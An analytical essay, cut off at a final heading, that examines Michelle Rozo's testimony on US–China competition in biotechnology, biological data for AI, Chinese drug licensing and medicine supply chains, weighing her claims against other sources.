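# Michelle Rozo on US–China competition in biotechnology and AI

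## Who Michelle Rozo is and what she argues about China

Michelle Rozo is an American molecular biologist and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that advises the US Congress. In testimony and interviews since 2024, she has argued that China is using state planning, state money and, in part, stolen know-how to overtake the United States in biotechnology. She has also argued that losing the lead would damage national security as well as trade.

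Biotechnology is the use of living organisms, or parts of them, to make products or solve technical problems. Human insulin made in engineered bacteria was an early success, and companies now use related methods to make cancer drugs, pest-resistant crops and industrial chemicals. This breadth matters because much of Rozo's evidence concerns medicines, while many of her warnings concern farming, manufacturing and war.

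Rozo holds a doctorate in biology from Johns Hopkins University and studied severe infectious diseases at a Navy research centre in Fort Detrick, Maryland, according to her official NSCEB biography, *Dr. Michelle Rozo*. She was principal director for biotechnology at the Defense Department, and in 2021 and 2022 she was director of technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that advises the president on security. She is now a vice president at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in companies whose technology could serve US intelligence and other national security agencies.

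Congress created the commission in the 2022 defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections* describes its task as reviewing how biotechnology will shape the Defense Department's work and recommending what Congress and the government should do. The announcement also named Rozo vice chair and Jason Kelly chair. Kelly is co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for customers in the drug, chemical, food and energy industries, so he had a commercial stake in the field he was advising Congress on. Kelly (2024) told a House committee that he was testifying for Ginkgo and not for the commission. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024) records that he stepped down in September 2024 to return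 to the company full time and that Young, an Indiana Republican, replaced him.

The commission's main product is NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), an April 2025 report with 49 recommendations. It asks for at least $15 billion over five years. To speed up American innovation, it recommends a coordinating office in the White House, pilot factories, simpler regulation and a government-backed investment fund for start-ups. To slow China down, it recommends limits on American investment in some Chinese biotechnology, selective export controls, and a ban on the use of certain Chinese suppliers by companies that work with US security and health agencies. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about $1.2 billion of the money would pass through the Defense Department's budget. Rozo told the trade publication BioCentury that the investment fund would work like a venture capital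 firm, outside government and under a non-governmental manager, which is similar to how In-Q-Tel works.

All the commissioners approved the report, so Rozo shares responsibility for its language, some of it much more lurid than her own. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) observed that the report treats biotechnology as a zero-sum game. It also noted that the commission finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and cut staff at the drug regulator. Both actions bear directly on the first of the two aims.

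### How China builds an industry, in Rozo's account

Rozo described China's methods most fully in a statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body to Congress, on 1 February 2024. She spoke as vice chair, as she did in her later testimony, and drew on her own commission's research.

The process she describes begins with planning. Rozo (2024) pointed out that China's last three five-year plans had prioritized biotechnology, and that a separate plan for the "bioeconomy" set 2035 as the date by which China should be at the forefront of the field worldwide. In *China's surging biotech sector represents both competition and lifeline for the US*, Williams (2026) reported a new five-year plan that aims for a biotechnology industry worth $522 billion by 2030.

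China supports the plan with subsidies, tax breaks and state loans. Rozo cited estimates that its central, provincial and local governments had together put more than $100 billion into the life sciences. By her account, the Chinese government must also buy only from Chinese companies, which gives them a protected market.

China also runs hundreds of talent programmes. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, offers scientists working abroad Western-level salaries, research funds and laboratory space if they bring their expertise to China. Rozo said that participants in such programmes must also recruit others. She relied on a 2019 Senate staff report, which found that some members had misused US grants and passed on research before publication. She also cited a study of 642 projects in which Chinese science diplomats had matched overseas experts with Chinese organisations looking for particular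 technologies. More than half of the projects were in biotechnology or AI.

Chinese companies also acquire know-how by buying American firms for their patents or data. Other actors steal it, such as the operatives Rozo mentioned who dug up research seeds from American fields. She put the total cost of Chinese intellectual property theft at $600 billion a year, but she gave no source for the figure, which is not specific to biotechnology.

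Rozo also points to China's state-owned companies, and her best example comes from farming. In 2017 the state-owned chemical company ChemChina bought Syngenta, a Swiss seed producer and one of the four companies that dominate agricultural biotechnology. The Chinese state now develops engineered seeds through a company it owns, while its regulators decide which foreign ones may enter the country. This also gives China leverage over American farmers, because seed companies will not sell a new engineered crop in the United States until the big importing countries have approved it, since a port might otherwise reject the grain. In January 2023 China approved eight such crops after a wait of about ten years, and one of them, a canola variety from the US company Corteva, was by then out of date. China also asks applicants for far more live seed than testing requires, which in Rozo's view helps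 Chinese breeders produce their own versions. This example is stronger than most of hers because China is already using its leverage.

Rozo overstated China's restrictions when she told the hearing, without qualification, that China prohibits foreign investment in biotechnology and acquisitions by foreign companies. *The Wrong Lens* (Senz and Zhu, 2026), a policy paper written for a European audience, describes many multinational companies as deeply embedded in China's biotechnology sector, which is hard to reconcile with her claim.

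### The step from laboratory to product

Rozo returns most often to translational research, the work that turns a laboratory finding into a product that can be manufactured and sold. The US government pays for basic research but has mostly left this work to drug companies and venture capital. She said in 2024 that China's government supports it heavily and often starts from American discoveries. A country can therefore lag in basic science and still gain the industry.

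Her figures came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2018 China spent $77 billion on basic and applied research, compared with $200 billion in the United States. Over roughly two decades, about 80 percent of Chinese research spending went to experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to improve products and processes; the American share was 62 percent. These national figures fit Rozo's claim about China's priorities, but they cover all fields, not just biotechnology, and do not show how much of the development money came from the state.

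The American market largely fills the gap for medicines, because a successful drug earns enough to repay many failures. In ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*, an interview she gave together with Kelly, Rozo explained that biotechnology for farms or factories takes about as long to develop but returns less, so investors stay away. A company that wants to replace a petrochemical with one made by microbes must also compete with an industry that already has its plants and supply chains. Government agencies do not make up the difference, she said, because each funds biotechnology only for its own mission, such as health, energy or defence. China can direct funding across those areas from the top and tolerates more risk. She added that the Chinese system also has limitations, but did not say what they were.

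### A claim that has hardened

Rozo's account of Chinese methods has changed little since 2024, but her judgement of their results has changed considerably. In February 2024 she called the United States a global leader whose position was under growing threat. On 8 April 2025 Rozo (2025) told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was catching up and "in some key areas, already overtaking us". On 4 August 2026 Rozo (2026) told a Senate Finance subcommittee that in key domains, above all in new medicines, "they are surpassing us".

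Rozo's position changed less steadily than those three statements suggest. In 2024 she had already described China as a leader in CAR-T therapies, cancer treatments that re-engineer a patient's own immune cells. In the opening letter of the commission's April 2025 report, Young and Rozo write that the United States is falling behind in key areas, but the first chapter says that for now it "enjoys the global lead in biotechnology". Both can be true if the lead is an average over many fields, but the report does not say how it weighs them. Two months later Rozo told an industry convention that the country "needs to remain in the lead", according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025).

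The evidence on medicines had changed quite a lot, and in 2026 Rozo relied mainly on the surge in Western companies buying rights to Chinese drug candidates. The public evidence outside medicines is thinner. In 2025 she told the House subcommittee that China had overtaken the United States in international patent applications in 2019, and that many of the Chinese applications were for crops altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. When she used the same fact in 2024, she added that the number of patents "does not necessarily indicate tangible advancements", only growing interest. She left out this caveat in 2025, although it was a good one, since the 2019 total also covers patents of every kind.

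Scientific papers are stronger evidence. According to the commission's report, American researchers wrote 45 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology in 2010, and Chinese researchers wrote 13 percent. By 2023, the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. A reversal that large is hard to explain away, although citations measure research, not manufacturing capacity. Senz and Zhu are sceptical of the usual measures, such as patents, capital and the number of clinical trials. They attribute much of China's biomedical surge to extreme competition between Chinese firms, which produces speed and volume but also duplication and uneven quality. However, they agree with Rozo that China's ambitions go well beyond drugs, to biological manufacturing as a new basis for industry.

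At the 2024 hearing, Rozo said that the United States lacked an understanding of China's biotechnology as a whole. It had some grasp of the drug sector, she said, but knew less about industry, agriculture and other areas because it was not tracking biotechnology as it tracked AI or hypersonic weapons. The gap remained in April 2025, when the commission recommended that Congress give the intelligence agencies more resources to study China's biotechnology. That month, Rozo said China was out-innovating the United States in drugs and "could" do so in agriculture, then in industry, and then in defence. Her later, firmer claim is therefore best read as a finding about medicines and a forecast about the other sectors. The commission also reviewed classified material and wrote a classified annex, so some of its evidence may not be public.

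### Military uses and the risk of misreading

Most of the US military uses of biotechnology that Rozo describes involve supply. Troops could make fuels, medicines and chemicals near the front, the way brewers use yeast to make beer. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is working on dried blood components that a medic could mix in the field, which might stretch the "golden hour" for treating a wounded soldier to a day. In 2024 she also mentioned lighter body armour made from a fabric like spider silk, sensors that recognise chemical or biological agents, and enzymes that break down nerve agents inside the body. She told ChinaTalk that the applications were "nascent".

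The threats she lists include biological weapons, enhanced soldiers and links between brains and computers. She ties these to China's civilian industry because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that civilian technology and information should also serve the military. Advances in commercial biotechnology could therefore help the army too. Her argument is about what China could do, and she gives no example in her testimony of a Chinese weapon that came out of the civilian industry. The report goes further and warns of genetically enhanced "super-soldiers", whose minds China would connect to artificial intelligence.

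At the end of her 2024 statement, in a passage that has had much less notice, Rozo told the hearing that states must avoid misinterpreting each other's actions and intentions if biotechnology is to develop safely. She compared biotechnology with cybersecurity, where the same tools also serve civilian and military ends and governments have built some norms and laws to deter attacks. If states understood and agreed on what their civilian biotechnology is for, a misreading would be less likely to lead to escalation. Military-civil fusion blurs the line between civilian and military work, which makes such an understanding both harder to reach and more useful. The 2025 report reflects part of this idea in its call to work on biosafety standards with other countries, "including China where prudent". Rozo did not return to it in her prepared statements of 2025 and 2026.

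### The record in Congress

Rozo told the Senate subcommittee in August 2026 that Congress had acted on 40 of the 49 recommendations and that 26 provisions had become law. The commission's August newsletter, NSCEB (2026), gave the same numbers as of 1 August. It defined "action" as bipartisan legislative action in either the House or the Senate, which can fall well short of a law, and counted a provision if it reflected a recommendation "in full or in part". The September newsletter, NSCEB (2026), added that the 26 provisions correspond to 25 recommendations, so about half of the recommendations are at least partly law.

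Most of that came early. In its review of 2025, the commission counted 21 provisions in law at the start of 2026 (NSCEB, 2026), and in its May newsletter it counted 26 by 1 May (NSCEB, 2026). The count then stayed at 26 until August, while the number of recommendations with some legislative action rose from 35 to 40. In August the commission was still arguing for the White House coordinating office, its first recommendation. By then, the armed services committees of both chambers had marked up the 2027 defence bill, which contained more provisions. The commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026, and it has begun to publish draft bills that no member of Congress has yet introduced.

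## Biological data and the contest over AI for biology

AI models for biology learn from measurements of living things much as chatbots learn from text. Rozo therefore thinks a country's collections of DNA sequences, protein structures and health records help determine how good its models can be. In a March 2024 ChinaTalk interview, she called genetic information part of the "code base" of biotechnology and said that whoever has the largest or most diverse one "has a chance to win out". Her commission was more definite in its 2025 report, writing in a line quoted by War on the Rocks that dominance will "hinge on who controls the most complete, accurate, and secure biological datasets".

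In her testimony and in the interview, Rozo discusses which country will gain from AI in biotechnology and how someone might misuse AI to cause biological harm. She does not discuss other questions about AI, such as whether developers can control advanced systems, and readers cannot infer her view on that from her remarks on competition.

### What a model learns from

The sequence of a gene is a string of letters. A model can find patterns in millions of such strings, but to learn what the genes do, it also needs records that label sequences with their functions. One record might pair the sequence of the human insulin gene with a note that cells use it to make insulin, a hormone that lowers blood sugar. With enough of these pairs, a model can begin to predict what an unfamiliar gene does, or to propose a sequence for a desired function. Kelly, then the commission's chair, compared this to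 training earlier models to recognise a dog from captioned photographs. Biological labels cost far more than photo captions, because somebody usually has to run an experiment to get one.

The best-known success, Google's AlphaFold, was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins they have measured, along with each protein's sequence of building blocks. AlphaFold learned from those pairs to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, a problem researchers had been unable to solve for decades. Kelly told ChinaTalk that in 2020 it "basically ended" the field's regular prediction contest. He argued that government should pay for more collections like the Protein Data Bank, since no venture capitalist would fund a resource that benefits everyone.

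AlphaFold supports only half of Rozo's argument. It shows that a large labelled dataset can make a breakthrough possible, but anyone could download the Protein Data Bank, so Google's advantage lay in what it did with the data. Edward You, a former government specialist in the risks of biotechnology, made a similar point to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026. He argues in *Prepared Statement of Edward H. You* (2026) that access to data matters less than who builds systems that can learn from it and turn the results into products. He also thinks that trial results, patients' responses to treatment and manufacturing records may be more immediately useful than genetic data. This is compatible with Rozo's views, since she told ChinaTalk that models trained on health records and past trials could help choose the right patients for new trials, and that AI would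 also speed up manufacturing.

### The race as Rozo saw it in 2024

Rozo (2024), in *Prepared statement by Michelle Rozo*, said it was difficult to compare the two countries fully in either AI or biotechnology, but she saw signs of "a close race". Two of her main examples were companies. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, claimed to have completed in 18 months, and at a fraction of the cost, a discovery process that normally takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars. BioMap, whose co-founder owns the Chinese search company Baidu, said it had built the first AI model for the life sciences with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

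Both claims came from the companies themselves. BioMap's figure measures only the size of its model, and a bigger model does not necessarily make better predictions.

Her third example, China's National Genomics Data Center, fits the argument about data better. Founded in 2019, it is a clearing house for the country's genetic data, with an archive of sequences and branches for medicine and farming. Many of its leading scientists trained abroad and belong to Chinese talent programmes. One won a place in such a programme while still working at the US National Institutes of Health. The comparable US institution is the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* ranks among the most comprehensive genomic databases in the world. The commission complains that the American center's data sit in separate databases that were not designed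 to be used together, as they must be to train a model.

Rozo also judged that the Chinese system "appears" better suited to research that combines AI and biology, because Beijing had made combining them a national priority for years and Washington had not done so on the same scale. She based this judgment on the two governments' priorities and did not compare what their systems had produced.

Insilico has since gone further than most of its rivals. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company seeks approval. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres, all in China. Neither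 patients nor doctors will know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The researchers will measure how quickly each group loses lung capacity over 52 weeks.

It is less clear that Insilico's progress counts as China's. Rozo described the company as having headquarters in both Hong Kong and New York, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. It announced the trial in English from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Chinese from Shanghai (Insilico Medicine, *英矽智能于III期临床研究GENESIS-IPF-3完成Rentosertib首例患者给药*, 2026). For an argument about data, the patients' location probably matters more than the company's. Chinese hospitals will run the trial, and China's export rules will cover any genetic data or samples they collect. Insilico is therefore good evidence of China's capacity to test drugs, but weaker evidence of a Chinese lead in AI.

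### The "ChatGPT moment" and its tests

ChinaTalk's co-host Chris Miller asked how anyone would know that biology had reached its own "ChatGPT moment". Rozo first answered that the moment would have come when 70 or 80 percent of drugs designed with AI succeeded in clinical trials. Nearly 95 percent of drugs that enter trials fail, she said, and those designed with AI were perhaps succeeding at a rate of 6 to 8 percent.

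She named designs never seen in nature, with new functions, as another sign. Both signs would come late, because she wanted to see the products on the mainstream market before declaring the moment reached. The moment might even pass unnoticed, since private companies own most of the tools and datasets and don't have to disclose them.

The clinical test is very hard to pass. The host, Jordan Schneider, objected that even a 50 percent success rate would seem to need a working model of a whole human body. Kelly answered that a model need only learn the relevant patterns, and that with enough examples of proteins that do and do not provoke a dangerous immune reaction, it could design one that does not. That is plausible for immune reactions, but many drugs fail because they do not help patients enough, and Kelly did not explain where the examples for that problem would come from.

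Rozo (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*, told Congress thirteen months later that "we are arriving at" the moment. She cited AI models that were predicting protein structures and designing drugs as evidence, but gave no trial figures. She now defined the moment as a technological leap together with "wide-spread public embrace", whereas in 2024 she had thought the public might not notice it. Rozo (2026), in *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*, did not mention AI or biological data, although the hearing was about biotechnology and health care.

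Her 2025 statement was premature, judged by clinical results. Insilico calls the trial it started in September 2026 the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. If that is right, no such drug has completed the full course of trials, so nobody can yet calculate a success rate for them. Drugs found with older AI methods may be further along, but one newly started Phase 3 trial is still far from 70 successes in 100.

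The evidence on new designs is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented proteins that its general-purpose models had designed by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19 percent, though in a separate experiment.

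OpenAI's models did much better at a narrower task. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound their targets. Rozo's second sign has therefore partly appeared, since these are new proteins that function. But binding a target is only an early step towards a medicine, and none of these designs is a product.

The OpenAI result also bears on her argument about data, because if a general-purpose model can come fairly close to a specialised one, the size of a country's biological collections may matter less than she supposed. I draw this conclusion only tentatively, since the experiment still depended on specialised models, which learn from biological data. Rozo's warning about hidden progress also holds up well. An internal model got the highest score OpenAI reported on a computer test of protein design,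 43.7 percent against RFdiffusion's 27.8.

### What a foreign state could do with genetic data

Schneider asked Rozo why he should worry if China had his DNA. She first discussed the competition over the "code base" and then the risk to individuals. A genome identifies its owner, she said, and someone could use it for blackmail or other targeting. She acknowledged that most people would not be worth a foreign state's effort. Yves Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium who studies genetic surveillance, confirms in his *Statement for the Record* (2026) that researchers can re-identify a person from a genome sequence alone, and that a leaked genome, unlike a password, cannot be replaced. Yet he considers leaked medical records, such as those about mental health or infections, potentially a much more concrete danger. He has seen no substantial evidence that Chinese authorities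 collect foreigners' DNA profiles for policing or mass surveillance.

Rozo worries that a company or country with a larger and more varied collection of biological data could design better products and win the market, even if no individual is harmed. This worry follows from her claim about the "code base". You's objection applies equally here, because the data are worth little to a company that cannot learn from them.

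Her most serious concern is that the same information could help someone develop biological weapons that evade detection and treatment. But she said that in 2024 AI was working "somewhat well" for small molecules, was at an early stage for proteins, and could not yet handle viruses or more complex organisms. She called a weapon aimed at one person's DNA "theoretically possible" and the overall danger "unknown". NSCEB's *Block China from Obtaining Sensitive U.S. Biological Data* raises a separate military concern that researchers backed by the Chinese army could use such data to enhance human performance.

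One of Rozo's examples does not fit her argument about genetic data. In her 2024 statement, she described how China gains such data lawfully through sequencing contracts with the Chinese company BGI, then cited the 2015 theft of 78.8 million records from Anthem, an American health insurer, as an example of "more nefarious means". She called these "personal records" and did not claim that any were genetic. In 2019, the Justice Department announced the indictment of two people in China for the theft. It listed the stolen data as names, birth dates, Social Security and health identification numbers, contact details, and employment and income data, and did not mention genetic data. The breach shows, worryingly, that hackers in China could take an insurer's files on a huge scale, but it is not an example of genetic data theft.

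### Closed collections and open ones

China treats human genetic data as a national asset. Under a 2019 regulation, anyone sending such data or samples abroad needs a licence from the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the government surveys the country's genetic resources. Moreau reports that the ministry grants few licences and that almost no genetic data leave without one. The rules bind Chinese firms as well as foreign ones, and the authorities have punished both the Chinese company BGI and the British-Swedish drug company AstraZeneca for violations.

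Moreau illustrates the effect with two collections of similar size. UK Biobank holds health data and samples from half a million British volunteers, and the China Kadoorie Biobank, run jointly by Oxford University and Chinese institutions, covers about 512,000 people in China. He found 16,446 scientific publications linked to the British collection and 551 linked to the Chinese one. He calls his count rough, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. China is among the heaviest users of UK Biobank, while studies of the Kadoorie data almost always include a Chinese collaborator.

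These figures support the commission's complaint that China takes data from abroad and keeps its own at home. They also suggest that the policy has drawbacks for China. Moreau has the impression, from a few conversations, that Western scientists are giving up research on Chinese participants. A collection that few outsiders can use yields fewer discoveries, unless Chinese companies are learning a great deal from it in private, which publication counts would not capture.

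Openness has its own risks. In April 2026 someone offered part of the UK Biobank data for sale on one of the Chinese company Alibaba's websites. Moreau notes that Alibaba and the Chinese authorities co-operated fully in removing it.

Executive Order 14117, issued in 2024, limits transactions that would give China and other "countries of concern" bulk sensitive data about Americans, including biological data. A law passed the same year bars data brokers from selling a range of such data to foreign adversaries. The commission asked Congress to oversee both measures, partly because a later president can cancel an executive order. It also asked Congress to keep reviewing which data count as sensitive. For example, scientists once thought information about gut microbes was harmless, then discovered that it can identify a person.

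A provision in the U.S. Code has since required the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress within 90 days of 18 December 2025 on how the intelligence agencies will help others respond when adversaries acquire biological data. Congressional attention has also spread to clinical trials. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked American drug companies about trials they had reportedly run in China, some in hospitals linked to the military.

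Moreau shares much of Rozo's concern about data, which he calls the main fuel of biotechnology research, but they differ on where China stands. In April 2026 he wrote that China "still lags" in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, even though it ranks second only to the United States in biological and health research and is catching up quickly. About three months later, Rozo told the Senate that China was moving ahead in key domains. Moreau gave no figures for the lag, and the two may be measuring different things, since he was comparing whole sectors with industries China clearly dominates, such as solar energy and batteries.

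### The Web of Biological Data

The commission wants to respond to China's closed collections by making American data easier to use, while controlling who may use them. Its proposed Web of Biological Data would give researchers a single point of entry to collections now scattered across agencies, universities and companies, starting with data from federally funded work. The Department of Energy would run it through one of its national laboratories. The commission also recommends that the government's standards institute define "AI-ready" data, which would include machine-readable descriptions and raw measurements in a format that lets researchers combine datasets. Finally, it wants Washington to fund automated "cloud labs" that researchers can operate remotely, which would address the shortage of labelled records more directly than a catalogue would.

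Security would vary with the data, with less protection for a plant genome from basic research than for a patient's medical record. Outside assessors would regularly check the system's defences. EBRC, a consortium of engineering-biology researchers, supported the idea in an April 2026 memo (EBRC 2026), provided that managed access both widens legitimate use and protects data that someone could misuse.

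Those aims conflict. Moreau surveyed technical safeguards, such as letting researchers analyse data only on a monitored platform, and found none that can rule out every attack. He still warns against trying to eliminate all risk. Academics depend on grants and publications, and if human data become too troublesome to use, many will study animals instead or apply AI outside biology. The United States would then have protected its data by making them less useful, which seems to be roughly what happened to the Kadoorie collection.

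Young introduced the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) on 11 June 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its energy committee. The commission's summary, NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), puts the cost at $340 million over the first three years and $80 million a year after that. The department would have one year to submit a plan, two to choose a laboratory and begin a pilot, and five to complete the system. Even if Congress passed the bill in 2026, the complete system would not be due until late 2031, more than six years after Rozo told the House that biology's "ChatGPT moment" was arriving.

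## Chinese drug licensing and the supply of medicines

Rozo focused her August 2026 Senate testimony on medicines. She told the senators that people often ask her whether it would be good if China developed a breakthrough cancer therapy. She called the question fair, but said that who invents a medicine matters less than who controls it and whether Americans can rely on that supplier in a crisis.

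China has already restricted exports of critical minerals used to make chips, batteries and weapons. Rozo cited its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. She asked why anyone would assume that China would keep supplying lifesaving medicines during a conflict. American doctors might have to ration treatments, and policymakers might have to choose between national security and Americans' health. Dependence on Chinese medicines could therefore limit what Washington was willing to do even if China never withheld them.

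Beijing has shown with minerals that it will use exports as a weapon, but that does not mean it has a comparable hold over medicines. Rozo's figures on that point were about licensing, which is a way of buying inventions rather than importing goods.

### What the licensing figures measure

Rozo told the Senate that drug companies had signed over 150 licences with Chinese firms in 2025, worth more than $135 billion in total. She called that "nearly triple" the figure for 2024. Caixin's *Chinese Drugmakers Strike Record $136 Billion in Cross-Border Licensing Deals* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 157 deals worth $135.7 billion, up from 94 worth $51.9 billion in 2024. The 2025 value was 2.6 times the 2024 value, so "nearly triple" slightly overstates the increase. The average deal also grew, from about $550 million to about $860 million.

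These headline values add the payment at signing to everything the buyer would owe later if the drug passed its trials, won approval and met sales targets. Since most drugs fail in trials, much of the $135 billion will probably never be owed. She gave no figure for the money paid at signing, which would better reflect what the buyers have spent.

Some Chinese developers do receive later payments. The *Around the Globe* column in DIA Global Forum, a drug-development magazine, reports that one received $10 million in July 2025 when its cancer antibody was cleared for first-stage trials in the United States. Another received $300 million that month for a similar antibody. The $300 million payment is only about a third of the average headline value.

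Rozo was right that 2026 was on course to beat the record. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) reported deals worth about $110 billion in the first six months, a figure from the Chinese state broadcaster.

The totals also include buyers from outside the United States. Fidler's *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech* (2025), a running list of deals, lists AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb as the three biggest spenders, each with more than $16 billion committed since the start of 2025. Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb are American, but AstraZeneca is British-Swedish. Wu (2026), in *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms*, reported nearly 100 announced deals between Chinese and US firms over about eighteen months. Rozo's figure is good evidence that the world's drug companies want Chinese molecules, but it overstates how much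 of the buying is American.

### The "DeepSeek moment"

In April 2025 Rozo told a House subcommittee that China was having a "DeepSeek moment" in biotechnology. DeepSeek is the Chinese AI company that surprised American rivals in January 2025 with a model close to their best, reportedly built for much less money. Rozo meant that Chinese drugmakers, too, had become faster and cheaper and could now out-innovate the United States. "These are first-in-class drugs," she said, meaning drugs that work in a way no existing medicine does. She said this went beyond "fast following", in which a company quickly makes a similar or better drug for a target that others have already proved.

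China's output of new drug candidates has surged. According to Goldman Sachs' *China Is Increasing Its Share of Global Drug Development*, Chinese companies supplied 46 percent of the new molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025, up from about 17 percent a decade earlier. *Beyond Efficiency* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, puts the share at 44 percent for all of 2025, up from 32 percent in 2020. But both reports count a close copy of an existing drug the same as a drug with a new mechanism.

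ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on Chinese industrial policy, comes closer to testing her claim. It found that China's share of clinical trials for the most innovative drugs rose sixfold between 2016 and 2025, to 30 percent, while the American share fell from 45 to 33 percent. On that measure, China had nearly caught up with the United States by 2025.

The two antibodies in the DIA column show why the label is hard to apply. Each blocks two targets at once, and the two pairs of targets are almost the same. Older cancer drugs already attack those targets separately, so only the combination is new. Two Chinese developers had also arrived at nearly the same idea, which fits Senz and Zhu's point about duplication.

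Rozo spoke as though the whole wave of Chinese drug candidates were first in class. Some surely are, but even her allies do not all accept that description. The House Select Committee on China is at least as alarmed as she is, yet its *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026) lists among its findings that Chinese innovation "feeds off of fast followers and, allegedly, theft". The commission's own paper, NSCEB's *Future of U.S. China Biotech Competition* (2025), is more careful than her testimony, saying that China competes head-to-head in key areas and is pulling ahead "in some cases".

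Another weakness of the comparison with DeepSeek is that DeepSeek competed with American companies, whereas many of the Chinese drugmakers in Rozo's figures are selling their inventions to them.

### Does a licence create dependence?

A licence may cover some or all of the rights to develop, manufacture and sell a drug. If China broke off relations, imports from China could stop, but an American company that holds all of those rights and has its own factory could keep making the drug. For any single medicine, a licence can therefore leave the United States safer than importing would. That advantage is lost if the company leaves production in China or needs the Chinese inventor's help to make the drug.

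The commission gave a longer-term answer in a report of 18 November 2026. *China drug warning* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) recounts that the commission examined 57 deals signed since the start of 2023 and found that Western companies were buying earlier, increasingly based on laboratory and animal data alone. The Chinese partner earns money and learns how to develop and market a medicine. Royalties and shares in joint ventures then pay for more research in China. The commission says that similar transfers of know-how helped Chinese industry gain control of markets for cars, semiconductors and industrial chemicals.

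This is a better argument than the headline values because it explains how current purchases could lead to dependence later, but it is still a forecast. Chinese companies signed about 250 licensing deals in 2024 and 2025 alone, so the finding also depends on whether the 57 are typical.

Chinese drug companies also depend on other countries. Groenewegen Lau (2025), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, noted that private investment in Chinese biotechnology had fallen to a seven-year low in 2024, which made licensing the cheapest way for companies to raise money without giving up shares. China accounted for about 4.8 percent of the global biotechnology market that year and the United States for 35 percent, so a Chinese company with an expensive new cancer drug needs foreign buyers. China would lose those sales by withholding drugs, though a government at war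 might accept the loss.

Two months after Rozo's testimony, Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, reported a draft Chinese policy that would ban or restrict the export of important drug technologies. It covers methods for making cell and gene therapies and for silencing genes with short strands of RNA. The draft gives some support to Rozo's comparison with minerals, because it shows that China is prepared to treat biotechnology the same way. But it concerns the technology behind new drugs, not shipments of medicine, and it came as Washington was preparing its own restrictions.

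### Ingredients and starting materials

The case that the United States depends on China is much stronger for old, cheap medicines. Manufacturers turn basic chemicals into key starting materials, then turn those into the active pharmaceutical ingredient, the substance that produces a medicine's effect. ITIF's *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging* (2026) describes how both steps have moved abroad, mainly to China but also to India.

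In her 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, Rozo called this supply chain "murky". She said that most ingredients clearly did not come from the United States and that China was an important node, but that its share was "still unclear". In 2026 she spoke of a "growing dependency" without giving a figure for ingredients, although better figures had appeared a few weeks earlier.

Doshi (2026), in *America's Drug Supply Chain*, told a Senate committee that China is the sole source of a key starting material for nearly 700 active ingredients used in the United States. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, told the House that as recently as 2008, American factories made nearly all the amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, that American patients took, but that China now supplies 92 percent of the drug's key ingredients.

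Neither figure measures China's share of all American medicines, which would be hard to calculate. For example, an ingredient that an Indian factory makes from Chinese chemicals counts as Indian in trade statistics. But an export ban does the most harm when there is no other supplier, so Doshi's count supports Rozo's fear better than any number she gave the Senate. Doshi also calls the problem largely self-inflicted, because American companies chose the cheapest manufacturers over reliable ones.

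The industry lobby PhRMA told the Commerce Department that it saw no security threat in most new drugs, whether they were produced at home or came from allied countries. AstraZeneca said that it "does not import medicines from China". Coalition for Prosperous America's *The China Dependence Big Pharma Doesn't Want Washington to See* quotes both to rebut them, arguing that these companies now depend on China for discovery and early development. Both sides could be right, since a company can buy its ideas from China and still make its products elsewhere. Rozo's testimony uses the phrase "biopharmaceutical supply chains" for both kinds of dependence, without distinguishing discovery from manufacturing.

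### Making ingredients with cells

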